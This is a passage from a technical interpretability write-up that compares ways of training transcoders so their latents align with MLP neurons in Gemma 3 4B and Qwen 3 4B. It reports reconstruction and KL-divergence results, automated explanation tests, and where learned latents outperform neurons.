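The Sparse Neuron Reconstruction Loss (SNRL) comes closer to the "red" example. Training starts with neuron initialisation and adds a reward for latents that a few neurons can explain. At each training step, the method calculates the cosine similarity of every latent j to every neuron i, separately for encoders and decoders. It then selects the four neurons with the largest

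|s_ji^enc| + |s_ji^dec|

and adds up their vectors, weighted by these similarities. If n_i^enc is neuron i's encoder direction, the encoder's score is

c_j^enc = cos(e_j, Σ s_ji^enc n_i^enc)

and the decoder's score has the same form. The extra term in the training loss is

−λ Σ_j (c_j^enc + c_j^dec), with λ = 0.05

This only encourages sparsity, so a latent can still depend on many neurons if that reduces reconstruction error enough. The comparison also takes a lot of compute. Calculating the similarity of every encoder to 20,480 neuron directions takes about as much arithmetic as encoding 20,480 extra tokens, and a training batch has only 32,768 tokens. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not report the training time. They halved the learning rate for NFT and SNRL because these methods were less stable.

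The table gives results for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with k = 32. The last two columns show how often the neuron most similar to a latent, or any of the next three, was among the 128 most active neurons when the latent fired.

| Training | FVU | KL | Jacobian alignment | Nearest neuron active | Any of next three active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.195 | 1.29 | 0.225 | 64% | 77% |
| Neuron initialisation | 0.209 | 1.16 | 0.238 | 66% | 70% |
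| NFT | 0.221 | 1.15 | 0.230 | 100% | 66% |
| SNRL | 0.213 | 1.38 | 0.232 | 71% | 57% |

Tying latents to neurons makes reconstruction only slightly worse, as measured by FVU, though NFT has 25 percent more latents than the others, which may make its result look slightly better. The improvements in Jacobian alignment are also small.

SNRL seems to have moved latents towards single neurons instead of combinations. The loss allows this because an exact copy of one neuron and an exact mixture of three both get almost the highest possible score. Under SNRL, 67 percent of latents had encoder and decoder similarities above 0.6, and the next three neurons were active less often than in ordinary training.

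A second test also showed no benefit. The researchers grouped the texts that activate a neuron by which latent was active. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then matched texts from two groups to the neurons closest to each group. It was right 73 percent of the time for the ordinary transcoder, 66 percent for SNRL and 60 percent for NFT. Simple clustering of the neuron activations, without any transcoder, gave 76 percent.

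These methods make the latents' weights more similar to those of neurons, but they have not yet made the latents easier to explain with a few neurons. Like sparse weight decomposition, they don't limit the connections between units.

### Better predictions with worse reconstruction

Pruned neurons are a poor replacement at first. On Gemma 3 4B their FVU is above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average output. The researchers corrected this by training a linear map on the pruned MLP's output y:

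ŷ = W_recon y + b

The map starts as the identity matrix and is trained to reduce both FVU and the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The corrected neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but a higher FVU, and the pattern was similar on other models.

They then added a second linear map from the layer's input, much like the skip connection that *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* adds to transcoders. This lowered FVU but not KL divergence, so some of what a replacement has to reconstruct seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

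Because FVU weights all errors equally, a replacement can have a low FVU and a high KL divergence, or the reverse. Suppose 90 percent of an MLP's output variance lies in a direction that later layers ignore, and 10 percent in one that determines the next token. A replacement that captures only the first direction has an FVU of 0.1 but predicts badly, while one that captures only the second has an FVU of 0.9 but predicts well.

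The comparison favours the neurons because their correction was trained on KL divergence, while ordinary transcoders learn only to reconstruct the MLP's output. A fairer test would give transcoders the same linear map and training. The map also changes each neuron's output direction, so the corrected units are no longer exactly the model's original neurons.

The table of training methods gives cleaner evidence that FVU and KL divergence can rank transcoders differently, because none of the transcoders in it was trained on KL divergence. Neuron initialisation and NFT both had a higher FVU than ordinary training but a lower KL divergence. Reconstruction error alone is therefore not a good basis for trusting a replacement, or for rejecting a sparser one whose error is only slightly higher. A low KL divergence does not establish faithfulness either.

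### Where learned latents do better

Learned latents represent specific phrases better than neurons do. The researchers tested 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", on the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each phrase, they chose the latent and the neuron that best distinguished it from similar text. In 75.6 percent of cases, the phrase appeared in the text that most activated the chosen latent, but it almost never appeared in the text that most activated the chosen neuron.

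The advantage depends on how the transcoder was trained. On Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7 percent for a Matryoshka transcoder but only 2.6 percent for an ordinary TopK one. On average, single neurons also did at least as well as single latents in 113 broader classification tasks on topics such as sentiment and code.

Transcoders may also be more useful in early layers, where neuron features are less common in circuits. Neuron features made up at most a third of the latents in the first third of each model, compared with at least 38 percent in the last third. However, there is also the least evidence that these early latents match the MLP's own computation.

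The third advantage is that latents are easier to tell apart than neurons when their weaker activations are included. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten excerpts for each of two units and had to decide which unit a new excerpt belonged to. It did about equally well for neurons and latents when the excerpts came from their strongest activations, but noticeably worse for neurons when the excerpts covered the full range. A neuron may have a clear meaning when it activates most strongly and several unrelated meanings when it activates less.

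The original neurons may not be the best target for a transcoder. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with an eighth as many neurons to imitate one of their sparse MLPs. About 150 sparse neurons, often with unrelated meanings, accounted for 80 percent of each dense neuron's measured association with the sparse MLP. If ordinary language models compress features in the same way, a latent that differs from the neurons could be closer to the model's underlying features than one that copies them.
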